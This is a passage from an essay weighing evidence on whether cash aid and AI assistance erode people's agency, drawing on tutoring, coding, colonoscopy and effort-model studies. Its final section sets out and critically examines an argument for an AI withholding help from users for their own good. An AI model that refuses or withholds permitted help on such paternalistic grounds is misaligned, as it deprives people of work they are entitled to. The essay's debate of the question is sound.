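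Richard Schulz and Barbara Hanusa described what can happen when a benefit ends. Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home for about two months. The study had four groups of ten residents. Those who chose when the visits happened, or at least knew about them in advance, did better than those whose visitors came unannounced and those who had no visitors. Schulz and Hanusa reported in 1978 that, two or more years after the visits stopped, the residents who had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same.

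In groups of ten, one or two serious illnesses can change the average, so the pattern may be partly luck. Also, when the students left, residents lost company and a little control, not help with a task. People can suffer when something good ends even if it didn't make them less capable. A decline after the helper leaves is therefore weak evidence of dependence, unless researchers can show that people lost an ability or willingness they would otherwise have had.

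### Taking the chatbot away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the AI trials most like the puzzle experiment. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States online, gave about half of them an AI assistant for a series of problems, and then removed it. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The comparison group worked on the same problems alone. Each session took about 15 minutes.

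The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had help.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably much larger than the true effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to ensure that everyone who remained could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

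If the AI group had the same share of weak participants at the start, about 44 too many stayed in. Suppose those 44 solved a fifth of the final problems. The other 141 must then have averaged

(0.57 × 185 − 0.2 × 44) / 141 ≈ 0.69,

which is only 5 points below the comparison group. If the 44 solved none of the problems, the gap disappears.

Liu and colleagues corrected this flaw in the second trial. They tested everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared, and used those scores to decide whom to leave out. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and took it away when the AI group lost the assistant, in case the change of screen put people off. The gap shrank to 6 points, which would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

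In the third trial, people read pairs of short texts and answered multiple-choice questions like those in American college entrance exams. AI users again did worse without help, this time by 13 points.

The evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence about their scores. The first trial is flawed because of which participants stayed in it, and the difference in skipped questions in the second could easily be due to chance. The reading trial found a statistically significant difference, but its sample was small. When the researchers left out the two AI users with the lowest scores, the share of skipped questions fell from 8 to 6 per cent.

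Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary work takes too long, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do. A simpler explanation for the scores is that the comparison group had practised more. Before the final problems in the second trial, that group had worked through eleven fraction problems unaided, while many of the AI users had worked through hardly any.

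### Answers and hints

At the end of the second trial, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The "before" scores here are calculated from the changes Liu and colleagues report.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved before | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
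| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, without AI | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start, so we can't conclude that answers do harm and hints don't. The 37 people who ignored the AI worked alone, as the comparison group did, but scored 12 points higher. The AI can hardly have caused that, so most of the difference must come from the kind of person who turns down an easy answer. People who asked for answers scored 12 points below the comparison group, so a difference in character or motivation could be large enough to explain their result too.

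All four groups did about equally well on the easy test beforehand, but that doesn't settle the matter, because keen and bored people can both add two simple fractions.

Other experiments have found the same pattern and have the same weakness. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't, and found no evidence that access to it harmed their later unaided work. But people who more often asked for complete answers did worse on the later test. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The researchers varied the cost of the help at random, but participants still decided whether to ask.

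A better test gives people different versions of the AI. Bastani and colleagues did this in a 2025 trial with about 1,000 high-school students, which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without it, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version designed to guide them towards the solution, which Liu and colleagues note partly removed the harm. The design of the help therefore makes some difference, whatever sort of student is using it.

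### Learning a skill with AI

The students in the Bastani trial learned less than they would have otherwise, rather than losing mathematics they already knew. The same is probably true of the programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people, nearly all with at least four years of coding experience, and had them learn Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI that could write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without the AI.

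The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the comparison group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, because some people spent much of their time writing questions to the AI. Shen and Tamkin attribute the comparison group's higher scores to running into errors and having to fix them.

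The researchers also watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three patterns, people handed over the coding or relied on the AI to fix their errors, and average scores were between 24 and 39 per cent. In the other three, people asked about concepts or had the AI explain its code, and average scores were between 65 and 86 per cent. Only 26 people used the AI, so there were few in each pattern, and again they had chosen for themselves how to use it. The researchers had also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which gave people a reason to hand the work over.

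Some trials have found that AI helps people learn. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools. Human tutors supervised LearnLM, an AI that Google had adapted for teaching, and approved about three quarters of its draft messages with almost no changes. Pupils who worked with LearnLM went on to solve 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils helped only by human tutors. Because both groups had a tutor, the trial didn't measure how pupils would have done by themselves.

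In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people with less education who had used AI for a task did slightly better on follow-up questions without it, and nobody did worse. These questions came straight after the task and did not require the same skills, so the result is not good evidence of learning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a third kind of result. Players of a board game finished with an average of 27 of 64 discs when they had AI advice and 22 when they didn't. In later rounds without AI, the players who had received advice had no reliable advantage over the others.

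An AI tutor can also fail because pupils don't want what it offers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen students used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial mathematics sessions. The researchers set the tutor to coach students rather than give answers. These students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as other studies have found for the site without an AI tutor.

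The students used the tutor on only about a third of the days they spent on the site, according to Chalkbeat, and often tried to get it to give them the answer or sent messages about something else. The trial shows that a tutor that withholds answers can be harmless and still do little good. It didn't test a version that gave answers freely, so we can't tell whether that would have taught these students more.

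### Studies that last longer than an afternoon

Most of the trials that found harm tested people within an hour. Liu and colleagues mention one exception, a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework still did worse some time later. For longer-term effects, researchers have mostly had to rely on studies of people who chose to use AI.

The largest study of this kind, by Strömberg and colleagues, used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students' homework marks rose after they adopted AI, but their marks in closed-book exams fell and they later did worse in entrance exams. We would expect this pattern if they were copying their homework. But the study didn't randomly assign students to use AI, so it can't fully rule out that they started using it when they were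 already falling behind or losing interest.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* avoids part of this difficulty by comparing mathematics problems instead of students. It used millions of answers from a commercial learning site over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Some problems were easier to hand to a chatbot than others, and some students worked under supervision. The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, so they inferred its effect from these differences. Students spent less time studying and learned less from the problems.

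These results make it more likely that the harm found in short trials also occurs in ordinary schools. But they concern teenagers who are assigned work and can get credit for it without learning anything. An adult who uses AI to learn Portuguese for a holiday has less reason to cheat.

### Doctors who already had the skill

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists who were experts before they used AI, so they could lose a skill, not just fail to gain one. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced this software, and the researchers compared examinations that doctors carried out without it in the three months before its introduction and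 the three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, based on 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the doctors really had become worse at finding adenomas, about six more patients in every hundred would have left with one undetected.

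There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

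A larger study has since found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

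| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first stage to the last in either group. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which looks like chance.

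The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. Those doctors also found about as many growths with the AI as without it, so they may never have relied on it.

Pedersen and colleagues note another difference. When researchers measured the doctors' work without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. Doctors' attention may have lapsed while AI was available and recovered once it was gone. If so, the harm is closer to temporary inattention than to a loss of skill.

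Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates held up over three years in which they also used AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal, but doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large and lasting loss of expert skill unlikely with this kind of AI, which marks possible polyps and leaves the doctor to examine and remove them. An AI that performed the whole procedure would give doctors far less practice.

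### What a surprise removal can test

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial knew when the last payment would come and looked for work more as it approached. The AI users in the fraction trials knew they would have to do some problems alone, but not which ones. Someone who expects to lose an assistant on a certain date can pay attention while it works, or practise beforehand. The fraction trials gave participants no chance to do so, and in this respect may overstate the harm. But people who expect to have AI for life would also have no reason to prepare, so if it failed, they would be in much the same position as these participants.

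The low stakes matter more. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, so people who skipped a fraction problem lost nothing by it and may simply have been bored. A father working out a child's dose of medicine without his phone would surely try harder. The trials are therefore better evidence of how hard people try when nothing depends on the result than of what they could do if they had to.

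The task's low stakes are not entirely a defect, because effort would often have low stakes in a society where AI supplies everything, and nobody there would lose a wage by skipping the fractions. In that respect, a 15-minute task on a survey site is closer to such a society than the cash trials are, because work was still rewarded in those trials.

The largest limitation of these trials as evidence about agency is that researchers chose the tasks. Agency includes setting one's own aims, which participants didn't get to do. Suppose a woman who can't program uses AI to build a game for her grandchildren. She might score zero on a quiz about the code, and she would count as a failure by the measures used in every trial in this section. Yet she carried out her own idea, and she probably wouldn't have started without the AI. Because researchers chose the tasks, the trials also don't show that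 people with AI take on more projects, so they don't support an optimistic view either.

### If the AI never goes away

A defender of unlimited help can accept all the evidence of harm and still question whether it matters. Few people today can shoe a horse, and this does them no harm because they never need to. If AI is always available, what matters is how well people score with it, and in nearly every trial they scored higher with it than without it.

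The obvious reply is that help can fail or its provider can withdraw it. The American government cancelled Denver's twenty-year guarantee after a few years, and war stopped Kuwait's oil exports in 2026. Keeping a skill as insurance is worthwhile when

chance of losing the help × harm from lacking the skill > cost of staying in practice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 2 per cent chance each year of failing for long enough to matter, and that someone without a particular skill would give 1,000 hours to avoid the resulting loss. It would then be worth spending up to 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 hours a year practising that skill. That would justify a course in first aid or growing vegetables, but not a medical degree. Not everyone needs every skill, since a town can rely on a few people who stay in practice. However, if everyone depends on the same AI provider and it fails, everyone will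 need those few people at once.

How fast people relearn also matters. If lost skills return some time after the AI is gone, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest may happen with endoscopists, people need less insurance against a long failure. People who never learned a skill can't relearn it, so the results for students are more worrying than those for doctors.

Another reply, from Shen and Tamkin, is that people need skill to supervise AI. Someone has to notice when the code is wrong, and the AI users in their study fell furthest behind the comparison group on questions that tested this ability. The argument is strong while people are still responsible for the work. It weakens if machines also become better than people at checking, because a programmer who understands Trio would then catch no errors that another machine had missed.

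Even then, people would need to judge whether AI was doing what they wanted, which takes more skill when the faults are hard to notice. A man who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, but not that it contains something slightly poisonous. He would have to rely on another machine to detect the poison, and if the same company made both machines, he might reasonably want a few people to still understand cooking.

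The last reply is that people may want to be able to do things themselves, and a machine that does those things better can't give them that. This reply applies even if AI never fails or does anything wrong. Violinists, for example, still play even though there are plenty of recordings. The residents in Connecticut had plants that the staff could have watered, and more than half of the Rohingya workers gave up money to do a job unpaid. The benefits in the care home may have come from the choices residents were given rather than the plants, and the refugees believed that their work was needed. But both studies are consistent with the idea that people value being responsible for something.

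This gives adults a reason to practise only what they care about. Children are a harder case, because a ten-year-old can't yet know whether she will want to understand algebra. If she never masters fractions, as Liu and colleagues point out, she can't go on to learn it. Children also won't necessarily choose to practise. Many of the students in Tennessee tried to get their tutor to tell them the answer instead of helping them work it out.

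## Comparing the cases: money that pays for effort and help that replaces it

The table shows how far each case met the six conditions that would hold if AI supplied everything. "Partly" means a condition held only for some people or to some degree.

| Case | Enough to live on | For life | Everyone gets it | Work earns nothing | Help does the task | No jobs to return to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
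| OpenResearch | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Negative income tax | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Kenya | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Alaska, Iran, Eastern Cherokee | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Biggest lottery prizes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Kuwait | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Marienthal in the 1930s | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
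| Rohingya camps | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Care homes and AI chatbots | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |

No case fully meets more than two of the conditions. People had enough to live on only in cases where they could also earn wages. Even in Marienthal, where people were poor and could not earn wages, effort brought some material return, since a family that dug its allotment had more potatoes.

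More trials of the usual design would not fill the gaps. Corinth and Mayhew count $481 million paid to more than 40,000 people in the recent American pilots, all of which belong in the first row. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) recommends that researchers report the range of conditions they covered and limit their claims to that range. Cash trials have not covered conditions in which work earns nothing.

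### Whether the evidence can be added up

A forecast could combine evidence from the lotteries on large sums, from Alaska on paying everyone and from Marienthal on joblessness, but only if each condition has the same effect whatever the others are.

Evidence from cash programmes could miss McFarland's ripple, which needs payments that are both large and widespread. Alaska pays small sums to everyone and lotteries pay large sums to a few, so the ripple could be absent from both and still be strong where everyone receives a large sum. Kuwait comes closest to paying large sums to everyone, but it pays most of the money through jobs.

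Adding up the effects could also exaggerate the harm. The villagers in Marienthal may have become apathetic only because they were both hungry and idle, in which case well-fed people without jobs would do much better than they did.

### A model of effort

A small model makes the problem more precise. A person chooses how much effort, e, to put into an activity, and can then consume M + we. M is unearned income, and w is the return to effort, measured here as what each unit of effort adds to consumption. The person keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings:

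w / (M + we) + m = k·e^p.

The fraction on the left is the value of the extra consumption. It shrinks as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them. The next term, m, is the value of the activity itself, such as enjoyment or a sense of being useful. The right-hand side is the burden of another unit of effort, which rises as the person tires. A larger k makes all effort more burdensome, and a larger p makes the burden rise more steeply.

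Take two invented people who can each earn w = 1. Person A works only for the money, with m = 0, k = 1 and p = 1. Person B also values the work itself, with m = 2, k = 3 and p = 0.283. Without unearned income both choose an effort of 1, which we can think of as a 40-hour week. Now each receives M = 1, as much as they used to earn. For A the equation becomes

1 / (1 + e) = e, so e ≈ 0.62.

For B, an effort of 0.62 also balances the two sides:

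1 / 1.62 + 2 ≈ 2.62 ≈ 3 × 0.62^0.283.

Both cut their week to about 25 hours, so researchers who ran a cash trial could not tell them apart. A smaller payment would not separate them either. With M = 0.4, about the size of the OpenResearch payment relative to household income, A chooses 0.82 and B chooses 0.81. Both respond more strongly than real recipients, whose hours fell by only 5 or 6 per cent according to Vivalt and colleagues, but this does not affect how hard it is to tell A and B apart.

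If AI then takes over the work, w falls to zero. A's equation becomes 0 = e, and A stops. B's becomes

2 = 3·e^0.283, so e = (2/3)^(1/0.283) ≈ 0.24,

and B carries on for nearly ten hours a week. How much effort survives depends on m, which the cash trial left unmeasured.

| Situation | M | w | A's effort | B's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cash | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
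| Cash that shrinks by half of earnings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Very large prize | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Cash and a tool that doubles the return | 1 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AI does the work | Any amount above 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The model also shows why the separate effects don't add up. Cash alone lowers B's effort by 0.38. Removing the return to effort, while giving B just enough relief to live on, lowers it by 0.76. The sum is 1.14, which is more effort than B ever supplied. When both happen, effort falls by 0.76, because extra money has no further effect on effort once effort earns nothing.

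A and B begin to differ in two rows. One is cash that shrinks as earnings rise, as in a negative income tax. When the return is halved in this way, A and B differ by about two hours a week, which noise in a real experiment could easily hide.

Very large prizes are better evidence, because an extra dollar is worth so little to someone that rich that the wage hardly matters. The biggest Massachusetts winners, whose prizes were about as large as the one in the table, kept about two fifths of their former earnings. That is more than either A or B would earn, and it counts against the view that everyone is like A. The exact comparison depends on how fast the value of a dollar falls, which the model assumes. The winners kept jobs where somebody needed the work done, so their behaviour measures m under that condition.

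### Measuring the value of the activity itself

The closest thing to a direct measurement of m is a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, starts from an equation much like the one above:

income needed to quit = salary + (value of working − value of not working) / value of a unit of money,

where the values in brackets leave out pay. Interviewees who had jobs were offered a guaranteed income on condition that they quit, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising in steps of 10 points to 120.

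By 80 per cent a slight majority would have left, and at full salary about three quarters. A fifth refused even 120 per cent. One might conclude that most people are like A, but the survey can't establish this either. In the model, total satisfaction is

ln(consumption) + m·e − k·e^(p+1) / (p+1).

Someone may be glad to leave a 40-hour job and still find some of the work worth doing unpaid. One person might give up a full-time job for 61 per cent of salary. Another might do so for 64 per cent, but only if they could keep doing the work unpaid for ten hours a week. Both would refuse the survey's first offer and accept its second, so they would give the same answers.

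What people said they would do next is therefore more informative than whether they would quit. Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most in a job. Of the 26 per cent who put pay and benefits first, 79 per cent said they would turn to leisure or travel. Of those who cared most about purpose and learning, 57 per cent said they would volunteer or look after others. Like the answers in the Kuwaiti survey, these are only predictions.

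The model's weakest assumption is probably that m is fixed. A nurse who values being needed may find the work much less rewarding once a machine does it better. In the survey, people who thought AI was more likely to replace them would leave their jobs for less money, by two to four percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived threat. This is consistent with a falling m, but people who expect to lose their jobs anyway also give up less by quitting. Jacobs does not claim to know the direction of causation.

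The Rohingya workers who turned down money to work unpaid clearly had a positive m for that job, perhaps partly because they had little else to do. At the start of the study, refugees spent an average of eight waking hours a day on what the researchers recorded as leisure, such as napping or sitting idle. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the benefit came from the job's purpose for the community. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests work might still benefit people in a world where machines serve the community better. But the evidence is weak, because the study did not vary that purpose.

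The fraction trials come closer to showing effort at w = 0 when AI is available, because anyone could copy the answer and pay did not depend on results. In the second trial, about two fifths of the AI group said they had used the AI for hints or explanations, or not at all. Liu and colleagues checked the chat records and found that 84 per cent of those who reported no use had sent no messages. These people did at least some of the thinking when they had no material reason to. But the session was short and researchers had asked them to try their best, so we can't infer that two fifths of people would keep up a demanding project for years.

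### Funding effort and replacing it

The same arithmetic applies to help with a particular project:

result = what the help supplies + return to effort × the person's own effort.

Help funds effort when it gives people the means to act and their effort still affects the result. The Kenyan payments did this, and Banerjee and colleagues point out that a long-term promise of payments also lets people wait for an opportunity that suits them, such as a good school place for a child. Help replaces effort when it supplies the result, so trying harder adds nothing. AI can provide either kind of help, sometimes within the same conversation.

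An AI tutor can make an hour of study more productive, but the student still has to study, so the tutor supports effort rather than replacing it. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, and found equivalent learning gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial of 968 people in which participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

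Whether a chatbot acts as a tutor depends partly on the user. In a survey cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), 54 per cent of college students in science and technology used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers. The shortcut doesn't always measurably reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a short lesson in Esperanto. Those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions but did about as well as the others in an unaided exam.

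These students had grades or careers to think about. If AI did all paid work, a tutor would still help students learn more from the same amount of studying, but the learning would no longer raise their income. The tutor would be useful only to someone who wanted to understand the subject or be able to use it.

The grandmother who builds a game with AI is using it as a tool for her own project. The AI writes code she could not write, and her decisions about the characters and rules still change what the children play. In the table, a tool that doubles the return to effort keeps both A and B working harder than cash alone does. Another trial from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* tested a similar tool, an AI that wrote Python code, with learners aged 10 to 17. Learners with the AI did far better on their programming tasks than those without it, by 1.67 standard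 deviations, and the two groups did about equally well on a test without AI straight afterwards. The trial had only 69 learners, so a moderate loss or gain in skill could have gone unnoticed.

Once the AI makes better decisions about the game than she does, whether it supports her effort or replaces it depends on her goal. If she wants the best possible game for the children, she should let the AI decide, and her return to effort is zero. If she wants to give them a game she made, her choices still matter, even where they make the game slightly worse.

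Money can also buy a replacement for effort. In *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, Whillans and West (2022) gave some working mothers in Kibera, an informal settlement in Nairobi, vouchers for cooked meals or laundry. Others received the same value in cash, and a comparison group was paid only for answering surveys. The women averaged about 40 hours of paid work and 41 hours of unpaid work a week. The vouchers made the unpaid work feel much lighter, but after three weeks of help the three groups did not differ in well-being, stress or conflict at home.

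Women who ran small businesses earned 343 shillings (about 3.40 dollars) more with vouchers than with cash. Whillans and West had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but the pattern makes sense because the vouchers replaced cooking and laundry, and the women could spend the time on a business where effort still paid. Replacing effort in one activity can therefore increase it in another. If an AI also ran the business, the woman could no longer use the time that way, and any extra effort would have to go into something she valued for itself.

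Cash trials contain little evidence about time-saving services because people seldom buy them. In pilot work in Kibera, 82 per cent of women never paid for prepared meals, which is unsurprising given that they earned one or two dollars a day. Richer people also seldom pay to save time. Only 15 per cent of working Americans in one survey reported doing so, and only 2 per cent of working Canadian parents in another said they would spend a 100-dollar windfall that way.

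### Activities whose rules require effort

A critic could object that w would never fall to zero, because some activities are designed to need effort. Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (2014, first published in 1978) defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and players accept the rules because they make the game possible. For example, an article in the New Statesman (2019) points out that a mountain climber would turn down a helicopter ride.

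AI cannot achieve for someone a result that requires their own effort. It can put a person on a summit, but that person will not have climbed there. Many crafts are similar. A machine can knit a better jumper than a father can, but he wants to give his daughter one he knitted himself.

The objection is correct if "return to effort" covers any result a person might want. In the model, however, w measures only what effort adds to consumption, and a round of golf adds nothing to that. The value of playing belongs in m, which we can split in two:

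m = what effort adds under the rules × how much the person cares about it.

The rules of a game ensure that effort still makes a difference, however good the machines become, but they do not change how much anyone cares. Person A, who has m = 0, could join any golf club and would still stay at home. Suits argues that games belong at the heart of any utopia. This is a claim about what an ideal life contains, and it does not imply that people with nothing else to do would take up games.

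Rules against outside help also need someone to enforce them. A chess tournament has an arbiter to stop players consulting a computer, but a man doing a crossword alone has to stop himself asking an AI assistant for the answer. The temptation to accept help is stronger in craft than in sport, because the product is also useful. A father knitting a jumper as a birthday present may decide the evening before, with one sleeve missing, that having it finished matters more than who knitted it.

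How much people care about an activity can also change while its rules stay the same. Marienthal's athletic club lost half its members in four years, although its sports needed as much effort as ever. Hunger and emigration may account for much of that loss, and neither would be a problem for people with AI-provided abundance.

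## Whether the evidence supports an AI that withholds help

The father with the unfinished jumper has to turn down the AI's offer himself. An AI could also decline to knit the sleeve, on the ground that people who get everything done for them end up worse off. The argument for building an AI that withholds help in this way goes:

1. Unlimited help from AI would make people less able or less willing to set aims and act on them.
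2. That loss would be worse than going without some of the help.
3. If the AI withheld that help, people would keep the agency they would otherwise lose.
4. No milder measure would work as well.
5. The AI is entitled to make this choice for people.

The argument works only if all five claims are true. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each, assuming the ones before it are true, should be only about 33 per cent confident (0.8^5) that all five are true. Even if one is false, the conclusion could still be right for some other reason.

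### Evidence that loses its force in both directions

Cash studies mainly concern the claim that help erodes agency. If their results don't carry over to a society where AI supplies everything, optimists can't cite the Kenyan villagers who opened shops as evidence that AI help would be safe, and pessimists can't cite the OpenResearch recipients who spent their free hours on leisure as evidence that it would be harmful. Both groups could still earn money, so anyone who dismisses the Kenyan trial for that reason has to dismiss the OpenResearch diaries too.

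A calculation with invented numbers shows the double effect. Let c be the chance that a study and the target setting share the cause that matters. If they do, the study gives a reassuring result 80 per cent of the time when unlimited AI help is safe and 40 per cent of the time when it is harmful. If they don't, the study gives a reassuring result 60 per cent of the time either way. For an observer who starts out 50 per cent confident that the help is safe, confidence becomes

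0.5 + c/6 after a reassuring result, and 0.5 − c/4 after an alarming one.

| Chance of a shared cause | Confidence after a reassuring result | Confidence after an alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 25% |
| 50% | 58% | 38% |
| 10% | 52% | 48% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Rejecting the reassuring trials removes a reason for confidence, but it does not provide a reason to withhold help. An observer can consistently trust one study and doubt another, because the causes of some results are more likely than others to operate when AI provides the abundance. But the reason for trusting or doubting a study has to concern what caused its result, not which side the result favours.

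### Whether the studies of AI fill the gap

Trials of AI assistance are more likely than cash trials to apply to abundance provided by AI, because in them the AI did the task for people. They are the best evidence that help erodes agency, but they measured much narrower effects, such as a 6-point drop in scores on fraction problems. The argument for withholding help depends on a lasting loss of agency across much of a person's life.

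Liu and colleagues suggest how a small effect could grow into a large one. Once unaided work seems slow beside an AI's instant answers, a person is more likely to hand over the next task, which makes unaided work seem slower still. If this is right, a 15-minute session shows only the start of the process. But people might equally get used to switching between working with and without AI, as they do between driving and walking. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and acknowledge not knowing whether the effect builds up with daily use or disappears by the next day.

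Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, describe a different way for small effects to add up when an AI understands what people want and tries to provide it. In their computer simulation, a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value the person places on each action drifts at random, and after 10,000 choices the person still regularly chooses all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation also makes that action slightly more attractive, by 1/200 of the size of the random changes, and over time the person comes to choose one action almost exclusively.

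A tiny push can matter if it always acts in the same direction. Random changes of size 1 mostly cancel, so after 10,000 of them the total is typically about √10,000 = 100 from zero. A steady push of 0.005 per step adds up to 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 over the same number of steps, which is half that distance.

The simulation shows that an AI's recommendations could narrow people's aims, but the result depends on the assumption that every recommendation changes what the person values. The simulated person never gets bored and has no friends who prefer something else. The simulated AI only gives advice, so an AI that refused to write essays but still suggested topics could narrow people's aims in the same way. If Mitelut and colleagues are right about the danger, much of it would remain even if AI withheld finished work.

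### Putting a price on lost agency

Even if unlimited help does erode agency, the loss could be worth accepting. Mitelut and colleagues try to make the comparison precise. They define agency as having worthwhile goals to choose from in future and being able to achieve them, and they score an action by what it does to those goals:

score = sum over all goals of (weight × value of the goal afterwards).

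The weight is 1 for a goal that keeps or gains value, and a different number for a goal that loses value. This score is added to the action's ordinary rewards. The separate weight for losses is meant to stop an AI from justifying the complete loss of one goal by a large gain in another.

As written, the formula doesn't do this. Suppose a woman wants to write a novel and to learn Portuguese, and each goal is worth 4. If the AI leaves her alone, the score is 4 + 4 = 8. If it helps, the novel's value rises to 9, but she gives up Portuguese entirely because the AI translates everything, and that goal falls to 0. The score is then

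9 + weight × 0 = 9,

so the formula favours helping her, whatever the weight. The problem is that it multiplies the weight by what is left of the goal, and nothing is left. A version that subtracted a penalty for each unit lost would give 9 − penalty × 4, and the AI should then hold back if the penalty is more than 0.25.

Mitelut and colleagues are willing to set the penalty so high that no economic gain could outweigh a loss of agency. Others would set it near zero for a language the woman no longer wants to speak. None of the trials measured the penalty, and it is hard to see how a trial could, since its size is a judgement about how much agency is worth.

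A case for withholding help also has to account for what people lose when an AI doesn't help them. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and that failing to help is usually a real loss even when it is justified. The size of the loss varies enormously. A student who doesn't get the answer to a fraction problem loses a few minutes, while a man who doesn't learn that his chest pain needs an ambulance could die. A general claim that lost agency outweighs lost help has to hold in both cases.

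### Refusing, and changing the help

Liu and colleagues come closest to recommending that AI should sometimes withhold help. They describe a mentor whose student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems. The mentor eventually notices that the student is learning only to rely on help, and talks with the student about practice and persistence. They write that good collaborators "know when *not* to help", whereas AI systems supply complete answers at once and rarely refuse.

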